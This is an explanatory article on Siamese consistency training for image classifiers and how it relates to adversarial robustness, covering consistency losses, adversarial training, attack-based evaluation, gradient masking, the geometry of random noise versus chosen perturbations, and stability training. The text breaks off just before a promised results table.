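# Siamese consistency training and adversarial robustness

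## What it means to train a network to agree with itself

In Siamese consistency training, a neural network, most often an image classifier, learns from pairs of slightly different copies of the same input. The network processes both copies with the same weights, and the training loss includes a penalty that grows with the difference between the two outputs. Researchers add such penalties to make better use of unlabelled data and to keep a classifier's outputs steady when something disturbs its input. The disturbance may come from sensor noise, a shifted crop, or an attacker who has studied the network and wants a small change that causes an error. Adversarial robustness means accuracy under such attacks, and a classifier that is accurate on noisy inputs can still lack it.

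### Confidence vectors and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x (for an image, a long list of pixel values) and returns one number per class. Its last layer computes raw scores, the logits z₁, …, z_K. The softmax function then turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

This list is the confidence vector, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest entry. Logits of 2.2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog" give roughly (0.9, 0.1). Most papers call these numbers probabilities, but Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods*, caution that very often they are not, so a network with 0.9 confidence may not be right nine times in ten.

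Training adjusts the weights to lower a label loss, normally the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the confidence in the correct class. For a picture of a cat, the vector (0.9, 0.1) gives a loss of 0.105 and the vector (0.7, 0.3) gives a loss of 0.357.

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Li and colleagues show a photograph of a bagel that a network classifies as a piano after a change too small for a person to notice. The confidence vector does not reveal these errors. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attacked a network that classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

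### One network, run twice

Siamese consistency training uses one network, although diagrams usually show two side by side, joined at the outputs. The program makes two perturbed copies of the input, runs the network on each, computes a loss from both outputs and updates the single set of weights. This is what "two branches with shared weights" means. After training, the classifier makes one pass per input and runs at the same speed as any other network of its design, so any robustness the method provides must come from the weights.

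In its general form the loss for an input x with label y is

ℓ(f(x + δ₁), y) + λ · D(f(x + δ₁), f(x + δ₂))

Here ℓ is the label loss, δ₁ and δ₂ are the two perturbations, D measures how far apart the two outputs are, and λ sets how much agreement counts relative to correctness. Some of the many variants leave one copy unchanged (δ₁ = 0), and some apply the label loss to both copies. For a rotation or a reworded sentence, the plus sign is shorthand for "changed by". With λ = 0, the formula is ordinary training on perturbed data.

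Three choices of D are common for confidence vectors p and q. The squared distance adds up the squared differences between entries. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence adds up the logarithms of the ratios pᵢ/qᵢ, each weighted by pᵢ. The Jensen-Shannon divergence takes the average m of the two vectors and averages the KL divergences from p to m and from q to m. The table gives their values for two pairs of vectors, using natural logarithms.

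| Measure | Formula | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3) | (0.99, 0.01) and (0.79, 0.21) | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² | 0.08 | 0.08 | 2 |
| KL divergence | Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) | 0.116 | 0.193 | none |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m) | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.693 |

In both pairs the confidence in the leading class drops by 0.2, so the squared distance is the same. The other two measures are larger for the pair closer to certainty, where the same drop multiplies the confidence in the rival class by 21 instead of 3. KL also depends on the order of its arguments. With (0.7, 0.3) first, the value for the first pair is 0.154 instead of 0.116. Using KL therefore means choosing, perhaps without much thought, which branch counts as the reference.

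The choice of consistency loss can affect results. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*, trained three versions of one network on attacked images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. One version had no consistency loss, one had a KL loss and one had a squared-distance loss. The squared-distance version had the smallest gap between robust accuracy on training and test images, but also the lowest clean accuracy.

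### Why agreement needs labels

D does not depend on the correct label. If a model returns (0.5, 0.5) for every image, its two outputs always match, so D is zero for every pair, however the images are perturbed. No attacker can change the model's output, but it is useless as a classifier. Only the label loss penalizes it. On a two-class problem, such as telling cats from dogs, that loss stays at 0.693 per image, while a model that can distinguish the classes can bring it close to zero.

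This collapse to a constant answer occurs in practice. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, trained a network called SimSiam without labels by maximising the similarity between its outputs for two random alterations of the same image. Their method avoids collapse with a stop-gradient, which treats one branch's output as a fixed target while the other branch learns to match it. When they removed only the stop-gradient, the loss quickly reached its lowest possible value and the outputs became the same for all images. To test what each network had learned about ImageNet's thousand classes, they froze it and trained a simple classifier on top. Accuracy was 67.7% with the stop-gradient and 0.1%, the rate of blind guessing, without it.

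Sajjadi, Javanmardi and Tasdizen (2016), in *Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, ran each image through the network four or five times and penalised the squared difference between every pair of outputs. Because this penalty alone permits trivial solutions, they added another that favours confidence vectors with a single entry near one. On MNIST with only 100 labelled digits, the error rate fell from 5.44% to 0.76% with the agreement penalty and to 0.55% with both. A model that answered "7" with full confidence for every digit would still minimise both penalties, so the 100 labels are still necessary.

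Even with labels present, the balance between the two loss terms matters. In *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Laine and Aila (2016) started the weight of their consistency loss at zero and raised it gradually over the first 80 passes through the training data. When they raised it too fast, the network easily got stuck in "a degenerate solution" that did not classify the data meaningfully.

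### Relatives of the method

Several older or related methods also run one network on two inputs or train it on perturbed inputs. They differ in how they choose the perturbation, what the loss compares, and whether training uses labels.

The word "Siamese" comes from work on forged signatures. Bromley, Guyon and colleagues (1994), in *Signature Verification using a "Siamese" Time Delay Neural Network*, built two sub-networks with identical weights, each of which turned the pen movements of one signature into a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises the input. Training pushed the cosine of the angle between the two vectors towards 1 for two genuine signatures of one person, and towards −0.9 or −1 when one of the pair was a forgery. The forged pairs kept the network from collapsing to a constant output, which would have given them a cosine of 1. At test time the system ran only one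 sub-network and compared its output with a stored record of the signer. With the threshold set to catch 80% of forgeries, it accepted 95.5% of genuine signatures. The two inputs were separate signatures written by people, not artificially altered copies. Researchers on adversarial robustness later borrowed the name for pairs made from a single image.

Consistency regularisation means training with a consistency loss. It developed in semi-supervised learning, where only a small part of the training data has labels. Laine and Aila's Π-model is the simplest example. It evaluates the network twice on each image, each time with new random shifts, noise and dropout (switching off a random subset of the network's units during training). The loss is the cross-entropy on the labelled images plus a weighted squared distance between the two confidence vectors on all images. Laine and Aila point out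 that matching the whole vector is a much stronger requirement than matching the predicted class.

With 4,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10, the Π-model reduced the error rate from 34.85% to 12.36%. With all 50,000 labels, the error rate fell only from 6.05% to 5.56%. Both comparisons use clean test images, and the training perturbations were random, so neither measures robustness to an attacker. Later variants produce the second output differently. Mean Teacher, for instance, computes it using a running average of the network's past weights.

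In adversarial training an optimiser picks the perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the label loss on clean digits and the label loss on digits that they attacked afresh at each step. Error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the idea in the form that most later work uses:

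min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximization is over allowed perturbations δ, to find the one that raises the label loss L most. The outer minimization adjusts the weights θ to lower that worst-case loss, averaged over the data. If the true maximum is small for an image, no allowed perturbation of that image can fool the network. In practice a gradient search only approximates the maximum, so the guarantee depends on how close the search gets. Networks trained this way kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks tested.

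Consistency regularisation and adversarial training are closely related but not interchangeable. Zhang and colleagues argue that both pursue the same goal, the same output for an input and its perturbed copy, which is nearly right. If a network gives almost full confidence to the correct class on both copies, the outputs must agree, but two outputs can also agree on a wrong class. The methods combine easily. In TRADES, for example, an optimiser searches for the perturbation that makes the two outputs disagree most.

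| Method | Who picks the difference between inputs | What the loss compares | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature verification (Bromley and colleagues) | Signers and forgers | Two feature vectors | Genuine or forged, for every pair |
| SimSiam (Chen and He) | Chance | Two feature vectors | None |
| Π-model (Laine and Aila) | Chance | Two confidence vectors | For some images |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | An optimiser | One confidence vector and the correct label | For all images |
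| Siamese consistency training for robustness | Chance or an optimiser | Two confidence vectors or two sets of logits | Usually for all images |

The difference between confidences and logits in the last row is larger than it looks. Suppose one copy of an image produces the logits (20, 0) and the other (12, 0). Both confidence vectors are (1, 0) to four decimal places, so the squared distance between them is almost zero, while the squared distance between the logits is 64. A network can therefore lower a consistency loss on confidences by producing extremely high confidence on every input, which also makes it hard to attack with gradients.

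### How researchers test robustness

A threat model defines what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) formalizes the usual version for images, in which the attacker may submit any valid image within a distance ε, the perturbation budget, of the original. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε limits the change to each pixel value separately, and a common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 of the full brightness range. Under the ℓ₂ norm, it limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A white-box attacker knows the network's weights, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs.

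The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, giving x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). It takes one step and requires little computation.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same sort. Whenever a step leaves the permitted region, the attack moves the image back to the nearest permitted point. Attackers often start it from several random points within that region and keep the best result.

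AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, the third is another white-box attack called FAB, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and, in all but two cases, found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Robust accuracy under any attack is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, since a better attack may find examples that the first one missed. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

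Gradient masking is one of the most common reasons for such inflated figures. It occurs when a model's gradients do not point usefully towards nearby adversarial examples. Gradient attacks then fail, so the model looks robust even though such examples exist.

Very large logits alone can make the gradient vanish. With logits (2, 0), the confidence in the leading class is 0.88. Multiplying both logits by ten changes no prediction, but it raises the confidence to within about two billionths of 1 and shrinks the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the input by a factor of almost six million. A computer with limited precision may round that gradient to zero. Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 defence, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD had little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant, which also changes no prediction, was enough to give a much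 more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) distinguishes gradient masking that a network learns during training from masking that the defence's designer builds in, for example by processing the input randomly. Siamese consistency training normally adds no component at test time, so any masking would have to be learned, which makes it harder to spot from a description of the method. Plotting the loss around an input is a simple check. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports a loss surface so spiky, with so many local optima, that plain gradient descent was unlikely to find adversarial examples.

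An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. The attacker might replace a loss whose gradients vanish, or average over a defence's random choices. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the original papers had attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that such attacks cannot be automated. Adversarial training has a better record. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) still count it among the most effective defences and note that adaptive attacks have defeated most alternatives.

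## How random noise differs from a chosen perturbation

The two perturbations in a consistency loss can be drawn at random or chosen by an optimiser. Random draws take little compute because no attack runs during training. For small Gaussian noise, a short calculation gives the quantity that the loss penalises. The result explains how a network can be stable under noise and still fail against an attack of the same size.

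### The penalty as a sum of squared slopes

Take an image x with d pixel values and a network f with K outputs. The Jacobian J is the table of slopes Jₖᵢ = ∂fₖ/∂xᵢ, one for each pair of output k and pixel i. A small perturbation δ changes the output by approximately Jδ, so

f(x + δ₁) − f(x + δ₂) ≈ J(δ₁ − δ₂)

Now draw every pixel of both perturbations independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each entry of δ₁ − δ₂ has variance 2σ². In the average of the squared difference, the products of different pixels cancel, which leaves

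E‖f(x + δ₁) − f(x + δ₂)‖² ≈ 2σ² Σₖ Σᵢ Jₖᵢ² = 2σ²‖J‖_F²

‖J‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared slopes. If one copy stays clean, only one noise term remains, which halves the result to σ²‖J‖_F².

For two independent noise draws, the expected squared difference is exactly twice the variance of the output, whatever the size of the noise, so the factor of 2 does not come from the approximation. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this identity in *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* for robot-control models that compare two camera views. They give both branches the same noise draw because separate draws would keep the loss above zero even if the model's output did not depend on the camera.

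Ordinary training on noisy images already includes a penalty of this kind. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) studies single-branch networks trained on labelled inputs with random noise added. Expanding the squared error in powers of the noise gives the error on clean inputs plus a term proportional to the noise variance. That term contains the squared slopes and some second derivatives, but the second-derivative terms drop out at the minimum of the total error, leaving the sum of squared slopes. If the label loss is the squared error on one noisy copy, and a consistency loss with weight λ compares two noisy copies, the total penalty near the minimum is about (1 + 2λ)σ²‖J‖_F². A consistency loss with λ = 1 therefore triples the penalty that noise training already applies.

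The two penalties differ. Bishop's simplification holds only at the minimum and relies on an average over the labels, whereas the consistency loss has the form above throughout training and for unlabelled images too. With cross-entropy in place of squared error, Bishop found that the penalty divides each squared slope by y(1 − y), where y is the output, so the penalty for the same slope is about 25 times as large at a confidence of 0.99 as at 0.5. Both results assume small noise.

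An attacker whose perturbation is limited in Euclidean length looks for the direction that J stretches most. A step of length r in a random direction typically moves the output by r‖J‖_F/√d, while a step in the worst direction moves it by at least r‖J‖_F/√K and at most r‖J‖_F. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 pixel values and ten classes, the worst direction is therefore at least 17 times as effective as a typical one. Because of the upper bound, a network with a small enough ‖J‖_F is safe, to first order, in every direction. But small noise makes the penalty on that norm very weak.

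### A linear classifier with 3,072 pixels

A linear classifier with a single score shows the size of the problem. The score is w · x, with one class above zero and the other below. Each of the 3,072 weights is +1/√3072 or −1/√3072, about 0.018 in size, so the weight vector has length 1. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the noise level σ and the attacker's budget ε are both 8/255, or about 0.031.

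Under random noise, some pixels raise the score and others lower it, so most of the effect cancels. The change in the score has a standard deviation of 0.031, which is σ times the length of w. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights moves every pixel by 8/255 in the harmful direction, so nothing cancels. The score then changes by 3,072 × 0.018 × 0.031, or 1.74, which is about 55 times the standard deviation under noise. The attack and the noise both have a Euclidean length of about 1.74, and nearly a third of the noisy pixels change by more than the attacker may change any pixel.

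Suppose an image has a score of 1. The attack lowers the score to −0.74 and changes the predicted class, while random noise would have to move the score by 32 standard deviations to change the class. With logits (1, 0), the cross-entropy is 0.31 on the clean image and 1.13 on the attacked image, and adversarial training would work to reduce the second value. The consistency loss between two noisy copies is 2σ², or about 0.002, when computed on the score, and about 0.00015 when computed on the confidence vectors. Both values are so small next to a label loss of 0.31 that the consistency loss would have very little effect on the weights during gradient descent. By this arithmetic, small random noise should do little against an attacker, although some Siamese results from 2016 seem to contradict this.

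A larger λ or σ would strengthen the penalty. For the penalty to equal the square of the worst-case change, λ would have to be 1,536, half the number of pixels. Raising σ tenfold multiplies the penalty by a hundred. Either change shrinks the weights, but shrinking them all equally does not improve robustness. Halving every weight halves both the effect of the attack and the score, so the attack succeeds on the same images. Robustness improves because the label loss counteracts the shrinkage. The model can keep the classes apart with the smallest penalty by leaving weight on the patterns that separate them well and removing it from patterns that help only a little. Those weaker patterns also carried some information, so clean accuracy tends to fall.

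### The square-root gap in curved classifiers

The factor of 55 in the example is the square root of 3,072. When the attack has a limit per pixel, this factor depends on all the weights being the same size. If a single pixel had all the weight, the attacker would have no such advantage over random noise. When the limit is on Euclidean length, the gap is of order √d for every linear classifier, where d is the number of input dimensions.

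Deep networks are not linear, so the gap between random and adversarial robustness may change when the decision boundary is curved. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, showed a clear distinction between the two kinds of robustness and analysed linear and quadratic classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the analysis to general boundaries. They compared the distance from an image to the nearest boundary point with the distance to the boundary along a random direction. For linear classifiers, the distance along a random direction is √d times the shortest distance, up to constants and with high probability. The constants are loose for a single random direction because it may be almost parallel to the boundary.

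For curved boundaries, Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary from either side without crossing it. The √d rule still holds if that ball is large enough everywhere. For CIFAR-10 images and one random direction, the sufficient condition requires a radius more than 15,000 times the distance to the nearest error. Even so, they report that their estimates closely match the measured behaviour of state-of-the-art networks, which they take as evidence that the boundaries are quite flat near the data. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the analysis to sparse noise, quantisation noise and correlated Gaussian noise.

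The 2016 paper also covers an attacker who controls only part of the input and can use any combination of m randomly chosen directions. The attack must be √(d/m) times as long as the best unrestricted one. For CIFAR-10, if m is 1% of the dimensions, or about 31, the factor is 10, compared with 55 for random noise. Optimising over a small share of the dimensions therefore recovers much of the attacker's advantage, and in a large image a change ten times the minimum may still be hard to notice.

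### Networks that pass the noise test and fail the attack

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, give a related result in terms of probability. If a flat boundary lies at distance r from an image with n pixel values, and the noise is uniform within a ball of radius R around the image, the chance that one draw crosses the boundary is at most

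½(1 − r²/R²)^(n/2)

For n = 3,072, if the length of the random noise is ten times the distance to the boundary, the probability that it crosses the boundary is at most about one in ten million. If the length is five times the distance, the probability is at most about 3 in 10²⁸.

To check this on trained networks, they split CIFAR-10 into 45 two-class tasks, such as aeroplane against cat, and trained a small convolutional network for each. Their attack moved each image along a single gradient direction, and they recorded the shortest step, up to a Euclidean length of 5, that changed the class. For each image that the attack could fool, they then tried 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a multiple of that step's length. In the typical task, the network classified 95.8% of test images correctly, and the attack fooled 90% of those. When the radius was twice the step's length,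 at least one of the 2,000 perturbations changed the class for only 0.17% of the vulnerable images, rising to 2.57% at five times the length.

With noise ten times as long as the attack, the figure rose to 40.57%, far more than a flat boundary at the measured distance would allow. The boundary may be curved, or searching along one direction may overestimate the distance. If the true boundary were half as far away, 2,000 draws would normally be enough to find an error. On ImageNet, where each image had 150,528 values, the attack fooled a ResNet50 network on 94.2% of the sampled images, while noise ten times as long produced an error on 2.5%. This fits the theory, in which the gap widens with dimension.

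In the CIFAR-10 attacks, the largest change to a pixel averaged about 0.04 to 0.18, depending on the task. This is above the common budget of 8/255 (about 0.03), so the results are not comparable with robust accuracies measured at that budget. The comparison between noise and attack is unaffected, because Sutton and colleagues scaled the noise to each attack.

These networks had no consistency loss. The ladder network, a semi-supervised design, comes closer to Siamese consistency training. It adds random noise to the input and every hidden layer, and trains a decoder to recover the clean values from the noisy ones. Maroñas Molano, Albiol Colomer and Paredes Palacios (2017), in *Adversarial Training with Ladder Networks*, trained one on MNIST and tested it on the same test digits in three conditions. The error rate was 0.51% on clean digits, 0.61% when every pixel moved by a fixed small amount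 with a random sign, and 6.87% when every pixel moved by the same amount with the sign given by the gradient (FGSM). On MNIST's 10,000 test digits, the random noise caused 10 extra errors and FGSM caused 636.

The two perturbations differ only in their signs, so the comparison is clean. The test is also mild, since it uses one gradient step and a change reportedly smaller than the rounding error of an 8-bit image. PGD with a larger budget would probably do more damage. Learning to remove noise at every layer had left the network almost unaffected by random signs, but had not protected it as well against chosen ones.

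Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, tested whether adversarial examples are isolated points, which could explain why noise misses them. They added Gaussian noise to original images and their adversarial versions. The originals were very stable. The adversarial images were less stable but also tended to keep their wrong label, and restoring the correct label to all of them took noise much stronger than the distortion that had created them. This suggests that adversarial examples occupy regions of some size, which agrees with the picture of a nearly flat boundary with a great deal of space on the wrong side that a random step from the original image almost never reaches.

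### Training on random noise

Sutton and colleagues also trained new CIFAR-10 networks with random noise added to every image. The training used labels and no second branch, so it tests the kind of penalty Bishop described, at noise levels where his approximation no longer holds. The weakest noise was uniform between −0.1 and 0.1 for each pixel, with nearly twice the standard deviation of the example above. The strongest was uniform between −1 and 1, on images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The table gives averages over the nine tasks for which they report results.

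| Noise per pixel in training | Test accuracy | Correctly classified images that the attack fooled | Mean Euclidean length of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 90% | 0.91 |
| Up to ±0.1 | 92% | 94% | 0.51 |
| Up to ±0.5 | 89% | 93% | 0.82 |
| Up to ±1.0 | 84% | 90% | 1.01 |

The share of vulnerable images barely changed, and accuracy fell by nine points with the strongest noise. Successful attacks were shorter with the weakest noise than with none. They became longer as the noise increased, but Sutton and colleagues warn that this may be an artefact, because a less accurate network misclassifies the images nearest the boundary, and those images then drop out of the attack figures.

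The results vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. At the strongest setting, the share of all test images that the network classified correctly and that survived the attack rose in four of the nine tasks and fell in the other five. The largest gains were for aeroplanes against automobiles, where the share rose from 13% to 22% but accuracy fell by 12 points, and for ships against trucks, where the share rose from 21% to 28% but accuracy fell by 21 points. In most applications the lost accuracy would outweigh these gains, though the gains are real and have the form that the linear example predicts for heavy noise. For horses against ships, the share fell from 16% to 3%.

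### The case for a link between noise errors and adversarial examples

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from the same geometry and reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They argue that adversarial examples exist because classifiers make errors in random noise, and that work on either problem should help with the other. For a linear classifier with error rate μ on noisy copies of an image, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

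r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An error rate of 1% gives r = 2.33σ. At σ = 0.1 the nearest error is then 0.23 away, while a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away. A classifier that is right 99 times in 100 under large random changes thus has an error more than 20 times closer than those changes reach.

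For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with the distance to the nearest error PGD could find, and the two were close for most test images. They also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which needs no assumption about the network. If a classifier errs on a share μ of the noisy copies, with μ below one half, at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This bound applies to the noisy copies, so the argument for the clean image still depends on the boundary being roughly flat.

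Fixing the noise level largely resolves the apparent conflict with Sutton and colleagues. The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate a linear classifier's error rate in noise from a given distance to its nearest error. The table shows the results for a distance of 0.5 and images with 3,072 pixel values.

| σ | Typical length of the noise | Error rate in noise |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 (0.031) | 1.74 | 2 × 10⁻⁵⁷ |
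| 0.1 | 5.54 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.2 | 11.1 | 0.6% |
| 0.4 | 22.2 | 10.6% |

At σ = 8/255, no feasible number of samples would reveal the error, so a network can classify every noisy sample correctly and still be easy to attack. At σ = 0.2 or 0.4, ordinary testing reveals the error, and training that lowers the error rate has to move the boundary away from the image. The link is therefore useful in practice only when σ is a sizeable fraction of the distance one wants to protect. To resist an attack of length 1.74, as in the linear example, a linear classifier needs an error rate of no more than 1% at σ = 0.75, which is three-quarters of the full brightness range.

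Images with heavy noise are hard to learn from. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with σ = 0.15 and obtained 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. Their networks trained with noise levels up to 0.4 resisted small attacks better than ordinarily trained networks, but less well than adversarially trained ones. Randomised smoothing also uses heavy noise and keeps it at test time.

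Ford and colleagues also suggest measuring accuracy in noise as a quick check on new defences. Several published defences that had only masked their gradients did not improve accuracy in Gaussian noise. However, a defence can fail this check and still work against small attacks. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network withstood such attacks but was no more accurate in noise, which Ford and colleagues attribute to a decision boundary that does not resemble a plane.

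The gap between 99.9% and 77.5% suggests that a shortage of training images is part of the problem. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, approximated unlimited training data with a controlled but highly nonlinear visual task. Adversarial errors fell by 90% when they allowed only perturbations that kept the image within the set the task could produce. Training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect even without that restriction, and the remaining errors were mostly close to the true class boundary, where people would also be unsure. Few image datasets come close to unlimited data, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

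## Stability training and Siamese training

Two papers from 2016 trained image networks to give similar outputs for a clean image and a randomly perturbed copy of it. The first, from Google, dealt with compressed and resized images and did not test any attacks. The second, from the University of Virginia, presented a similar method as a defence against adversarial examples and reported a very large gain on CIFAR-10. That gain is surprising because training with small random noise does little to protect a network against perturbations chosen to fool it.

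### Stability training

Networks can give quite different outputs for images that look the same to a person. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016) shows two neighbouring video frames of a fox, which a classifier scored at 27% and 63% for "fox". Saving a picture as a JPEG, shrinking it to a thumbnail or cropping its edges can have a similar effect. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, had also co-written the paper that introduced FGSM, but the disturbances here came from ordinary image processing.

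Their training loss is

L(x, x′) = L₀(x) + α · D(f(x), f(x′))

L₀ is the loss for the original task, x′ is the image with fresh Gaussian noise added to every pixel, and α sets the weight of the stability term. This objective is the general consistency loss with one copy left clean and the label loss applied only to that copy.

Zheng and colleagues had first tried training on noisy images directly. The network was given a query image and two others, and had to place the more similar one closer to the query. Their score is the number of correctly ranked triplets minus the number of wrongly ranked ones, counting only triplets with an image among the 30 results nearest to the query. The score was 7,312 without noise, 6,300 when they added training images with noise of σ = 0.1, and 5,065 with σ = 0.2. They call this underfitting, meaning that the network no longer learns the task well. Stability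 training only requires the network to give about the same output for a noisy image as for the clean one, not to rank or classify the noisy image correctly.

This explanation is plausible, but other features of the method may also have helped. Zheng and colleagues considered only values of α between 0.001 and 1. To save computation, they first trained the network without the stability term, then used the term to fine-tune only the final layers. They report that this performed as well as training the whole network with the term from the start. A lightly weighted penalty that changes only the final layers probably carries less risk of degrading what the network has learned.

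For classification, they describe D as the KL divergence, but the formula they give is the cross-entropy between the two confidence vectors:

D(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

This penalty equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of p, which measures how undecided the clean prediction is. Because of the entropy term, the penalty does not fall to zero when the two predictions agree perfectly. If both vectors are (0.9, 0.1), the penalty is 0.325, and if both are (0.99, 0.01), it is 0.056. A network can therefore lower this loss by becoming more confident, without making its two outputs agree any better.

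The classification test used ImageNet and a network called Inception. JPEG quality runs up to 100, and lower values mean stronger compression.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Stability training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 75.1% | 75.7% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 61.1% | 67.9% |

The two networks score the same on the original images, within a statistical error of about 0.3 points. Heavy compression lowered the ordinary network's score by 16.7 points, and stability training recovered 6.8 of them.

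In the ranking test, the score rose by 74 on JPEG images, 24 on cropped images and 12 on thumbnails. It rose by 56 on undistorted images, more than on cropped images or thumbnails, so the method did not specifically improve robustness to those two distortions. Zheng and colleagues note that JPEG compression leaves fairly unstructured noise, while cropping and resizing produce differences that follow the edges in the picture. The gain was thus largest for the distortion most like the Gaussian noise used in training. An adversarial perturbation depends closely on the network's gradients and is less like that noise than any of these distortions. Later work also used stability training in randomised smoothing.

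### Siamese training and the theory behind it

Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Under Adversarial Noise*, argue that the usual definition of an adversarial example leaves out the oracle, their term for the process that decides the correct label. For photographs, the oracle is usually a person. Whether a change is "small" should depend on the oracle's measure of size. An altered image is then adversarial if the network puts it in a different class from the original and the oracle does not.

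The theory splits the network into a feature extractor g₁, which is every layer before the last, and a simple classifier on top. The distance d₁ measures how far apart two images are in the network's features, and d₂ measures how far apart they are in the oracle's. By the main theorem, the network is robust if images that are close under d₂ are always close under d₁.

A spam filter can fail, for example, if it uses words printed in a font too small to read, because an attacker can change those words without the reader noticing. The original and altered e-mails look the same to the reader, but the filter places them far apart. Wang, Gao and Qi argue that a single unnecessary feature destroys robustness in their strict sense, however well the rest of the network is trained.

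Siamese training is meant to bring the two distances closer together. Since nobody can write down d₂ for a person, pixel distance stands in for it. The network processes an image x and a slightly perturbed copy x′, and training adjusts the weights w to reduce

‖g₁(x; w) − g₁(x′; w)‖₂

Distance in feature space is the Euclidean distance between two images' feature vectors before the last layer. Wang, Gao and Qi picture an ellipsoid around an image x that contains the images whose feature vectors are close to that of x. In an ordinary network, the ellipsoid is very thin in some directions, so a small change to x in one of those directions moves it far in feature space. Training should make the ellipsoid rounder.

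The theorem gives a reason to compare features, but no useful estimate of how large a perturbation the resulting network can withstand. It requires only that sufficiently close pairs under d₂ are close under d₁, and "sufficiently" can mean a distance far below any realistic budget. The linear classifier with 3,072 pixels meets this requirement with pixel distance as d₂. If no pixel changes by more than δ, the score changes by at most 55δ, which goes to zero as δ does. Yet an attack with a budget of 8/255 can change the class.

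The second gap is in the training pairs. The theorem requires closeness for every nearby image, including the worst one, but the published algorithm generates x′ by adding a random perturbation of limited Euclidean length to x, and it runs no attack during training. A thin ellipsoid can meet the closeness condition on almost all of these pairs, because a random perturbation has only a small component along the ellipsoid's thin directions.

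The loss above also has no label term to prevent collapse, and shrinking all the features together would lower it. The network did not collapse, and it still classified 93.96% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. This may be because the algorithm starts from the weights of an existing classifier. In an early version of the paper, Wang, Gao and Qi also tested the feature penalty together with a label loss. Under an attack of strength 10, explained below, adding the label loss raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 53.71% to 57.27%. In a later version, the accuracy for the feature penalty alone, the paper's main result, is 65.98%, about 12 points higher than before, while the figures for the ordinary network and for stability training are unchanged.

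### Results under a single-step attack

Wang, Gao and Qi tested their networks with FGSM at strengths from 1 to 10, where a strength of 10 changes each pixel by 10 of the 255 brightness levels. They compared Siamese training with an ordinary network and with stability training. On MNIST, they also compared it with adversarial training. The table gives the accuracies from the later version.

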